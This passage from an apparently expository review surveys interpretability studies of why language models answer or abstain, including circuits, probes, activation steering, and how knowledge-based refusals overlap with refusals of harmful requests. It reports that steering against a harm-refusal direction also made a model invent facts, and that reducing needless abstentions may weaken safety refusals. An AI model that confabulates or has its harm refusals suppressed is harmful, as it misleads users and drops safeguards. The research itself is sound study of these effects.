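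Kumaran and colleagues conclude that models decide in two stages, first forming an answer with some confidence, then comparing that confidence with a threshold. DeepSeek, Qwen and Gemma models behaved similarly, although Gemma hardly ever abstained under the original fourth-phase prompt. The researchers tried 20 rewordings and used one that made Gemma always abstain at a threshold of 100%. They left out Llama 3.1 70B, which had abstained on only 4% of questions in the second phase. The evidence therefore describes how models decide once a prompt gets them to abstain reasonably often.

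### When a signal doesn't stop the answer

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, start from the opposite observation, that models often answer even though their activations indicate that they shouldn't. They tested ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. A third of the questions either had no definitive answer or were answerable counterparts of such questions. The rest came with a passage or documents that sometimes lacked the information needed to answer. The study leaves out wrong answers to answerable questions, so it doesn't test failed recall directly.

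Just before the model writes its first token, they compute

Δ = highest score of any token that starts an answer − highest score of any token that starts an abstention

A Δ of zero or more indicates a preference for answering. The sign of Δ matched the model's subsequent behavior in 97.6% of cases. Δ tended to be lower for unanswerable questions, with an average AUC of 0.81, but it was still positive for 27% of them.

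Since each layer adds its output to a running total, Δ is approximately a sum of contributions from the model's attention heads and the other blocks between them. Nguyen and colleagues put an adjustable gate on every component and trained the gates to raise Δ on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They repeated the training with added pressure to close all the gates, then with added pressure to open them. They call components commitment-promoting if their gates stayed open despite the pressure to close, and abstention-promoting if their gates stayed closed despite the pressure to open. The two groups together made up about 5% of components in a typical model.

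The components that promote answering tended to be in earlier layers than those that promote abstention. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that a preference for answering builds up early and that the later push towards abstention is often too weak to reverse it. When they amplified the answer-promoting components up to threefold, needless abstentions fell from 32% to 21%, but answers to unanswerable questions rose from 30% to 42%. Amplifying the abstention-promoting components had the opposite effects.

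Removing the commitment-promoting components gave a more puzzling result. Models should have abstained more, but most of the changes were from abstaining to answering (31.7%, against 3.4% in the other direction). The models also became much worse at telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones. The way the gates were trained may explain this. Training keeps a gate open if its component favours answering more on answerable questions than on unanswerable ones, so it selects components that distinguish the questions, not necessarily ones that always favour answering. Without that information, these models seem to default to answering.

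The gap appears wider in an experiment with Llama 3.1 8B. A probe on a middle layer separated 2,338 answerable questions from 1,031 unanswerable ones with a balanced accuracy of 97.4% (the average of its accuracy on the two groups), but the model abstained on only 24.4% of the unanswerable questions.

Both figures have limitations. The unanswerable questions include hypothetical and subjective ones, so the probe may have detected their wording rather than a sign of ignorance. Kamiński and colleagues' probes had the same problem. Discussing a subjective question can also be a reasonable reply, but it doesn't count as abstaining. The labels came from a small model, and its judgements were checked by hand on only 15 replies.

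Llama also abstained on 641 of the answerable questions (27%), slightly more often than on the unanswerable ones. Many of the answerable questions are trivia, and the model may have declined some because it couldn't recall the answer. If so, its abstentions depended partly on a signal other than the one the probe detected. The experiment didn't include steering, so it can't establish that the model ignores the probe's signal.

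### Changing the first words but not the answer

Steering a model's activations may change how a reply begins without changing whether the model gives an answer. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* reports a steering test on Qwen3-1.7B, whose refusals nearly always open with a phrase such as "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023". A change about as large as the activations themselves made 29 of 30 wrong answers start with a refusal phrase, but only 9 ended as refusals. In the others, the model still gave an answer.

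Writing the opening words into the reply, without changing the activations, also produced refusals about a third of the time. Steering along the direction seems to have determined only the first word, with the rest following from ordinary text generation. This is the risk of steering close to the output, where a probe may detect a refusal that the model is already about to write.

Pushing the signal the other way, to suppress refusal, turned 23 of 30 refusals into wrong answers, while 28 of 30 correct answers stayed correct under the same push. Suppressing refusal therefore didn't reveal hidden knowledge, but there may have been none. All of Qwen's refusals were about events after its training data ended, which suggests that they were triggered by the date in the question rather than by a failure to recall.

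Gemma 2 2B was easier to steer. Pushes smaller than its own activations turned 30 to 40% of wrong answers into refusals, compared with 3 to 20% for random directions. The paper argues that Qwen3-1.7B answers by default, whereas Gemma 2 and Claude 3.5 Haiku decline by default, and it attributes the difference to post-training. Llama 3.2 3B declined 97.5% of the questions about recent events that it didn't get right. Its model family's post-training included refusals for questions that the model confidently got wrong.

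### Whether a badly placed threshold explains the gap

The two bodies of evidence don't contradict each other outright. A model could use a signal but compare it with the wrong threshold. Changing the signal would then change the reply, even though the model still answers far too often. If so, most errors should be of one kind, either needless abstentions or unwarranted answers. The model should also show stronger signs of ignorance on the questions where it abstains than on those it answers, and moving the threshold should remove many of the errors.

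GPT-4o fits this pattern when the prompt states a threshold, since it responds to both the threshold and its own confidence but abstains too readily. Llama 3.1 70B might do the opposite, with a threshold so low that it almost never abstains. If the roughly 40 questions it declined were the ones it was least confident about, that would point to a low threshold rather than an unused signal.

The ten models in the commit-abstain study made both kinds of error at similar rates, abstaining on 32% of answerable questions and answering 30% of unanswerable ones. Δ separated the two types of test question with an average AUC of 0.78. If its values for each type follow bell curves of equal width, the best possible threshold would give an accuracy of about 71%, only slightly above the 69% that the models achieved with a threshold of zero.

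A small classifier did much better when Nguyen and colleagues gave it the contributions of the selected components separately, with an AUC of 0.86 and an accuracy of 81%. Changing the threshold cannot raise an AUC, so the components must contain some information about answerability that is lost when the model adds them up. Most of the improvement came from a drop in needless abstentions, from 32% to 13%. The figures imply that answers to unanswerable questions fell only from 30% to about 25%. The classifier learned from labelled examples, but it also improved accuracy on two new question sets, by about 7 points on average.

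In Llama 3.1 8B, the activations for unanswerable questions that the model answered lay further towards the "unanswerable" side than the activations for those it declined. Moving a threshold along that direction would therefore stop the wrong replies first. A stricter threshold might reduce errors, but the existing one can't explain which questions the model declines.

A bad threshold explains some of the gap, but not all of it. Whether the model answers also seems to depend on how familiar a name is, dates in the question, the wording of the prompt and habits learned in post-training. A signal that predicts errors well may have only a weak influence compared with these factors. Training could strengthen that influence, whereas a new threshold would only change how often the model abstains.

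The steering results above come mainly from open models with at most 27 billion parameters, because outsiders can't change the activations of a closed model. Nguyen and colleagues also found their circuit in models with 27 and 35 billion parameters, but some effects may weaken with size, as they did in Ferrando and colleagues' experiments. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku date from 2024, and newer models may behave differently, because post-training can apparently reverse whether a model answers or declines by default.

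### Ignorance and harm

Models also decline requests because they are harmful, and a reply such as "I can't help with that" could come from the same components as "I don't know". Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, compared three reasons for declining, which were ambiguity, missing knowledge and harm. For each, they wrote pairs of requests that share a template:

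| Reason | Should decline or ask | Should answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | When did the film *Casino Royale* come out? | When did the 2006 film *Casino Royale* come out? |
| Missing knowledge | Who wrote the novel *Starlight Reverie*? (invented) | Who wrote the novel *Pride and Prejudice*? |
| Harm | How to pick the lock on a front door | How to draft a weekly meal plan |

Subtracting the average activations for the right-hand column from those for the left gives a direction for each reason to abstain. In the middle layers of Qwen3-4B, pushing activations along the direction for ambiguity or the one for missing knowledge made the model decline more of the requests it should decline. The model already declined all the harmful requests, so that rate could not rise. Pushing against any of the directions made it abstain less. But pushing it to abstain also made it decline more requests that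 it should have answered, so the effect was more like lowering the threshold for declining than improving the model's judgement.

When the researchers pushed against the harm direction, Qwen3-4B also became more likely to invent facts. They asked it who played a character named Susie Trenton in the film *When We First Met*. Before the push, it replied that it didn't recall any such character. Afterward, it named an actress who doesn't exist. The ambiguity direction, however, had almost no effect on how the model responded to harmful requests.

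Itai and colleagues conclude that the directions share a common component, but it is small. The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular. For missing knowledge and harm it was 0.19, and for the other pairs 0.16 and 0.09. Random directions in a space of this size would typically give about 0.02, so the overlap is probably not due to chance. It may be enough to explain the invented actress, since a push of 16 units along the harm direction moves the activations about 3 units along the one for missing knowledge (16 × 0.19), and pushes of 2 to 4 units could have a noticeable effect. This estimate is rough because the two directions come from different layers.

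*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) found much more overlap. As Itai and colleagues summarise it, refusals for lack of knowledge and refusals for safety share a dominant component in three models, and the differences emerge mainly in the late layers. Probes trained on safety refusals also worked better on knowledge refusals than probes trained on knowledge refusals did on safety refusals. Both papers found some overlap, and different models and prompts may explain why they disagree about its size.

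Any overlap could matter to developers. Itai and colleagues warn that a change meant to reduce needless "I don't know" replies could also weaken refusals of harmful requests. They showed the reverse effect by steering, but ordinary training might not work the same way. A developer could check this by testing the model on harmful requests before and after training it to answer more factual questions.
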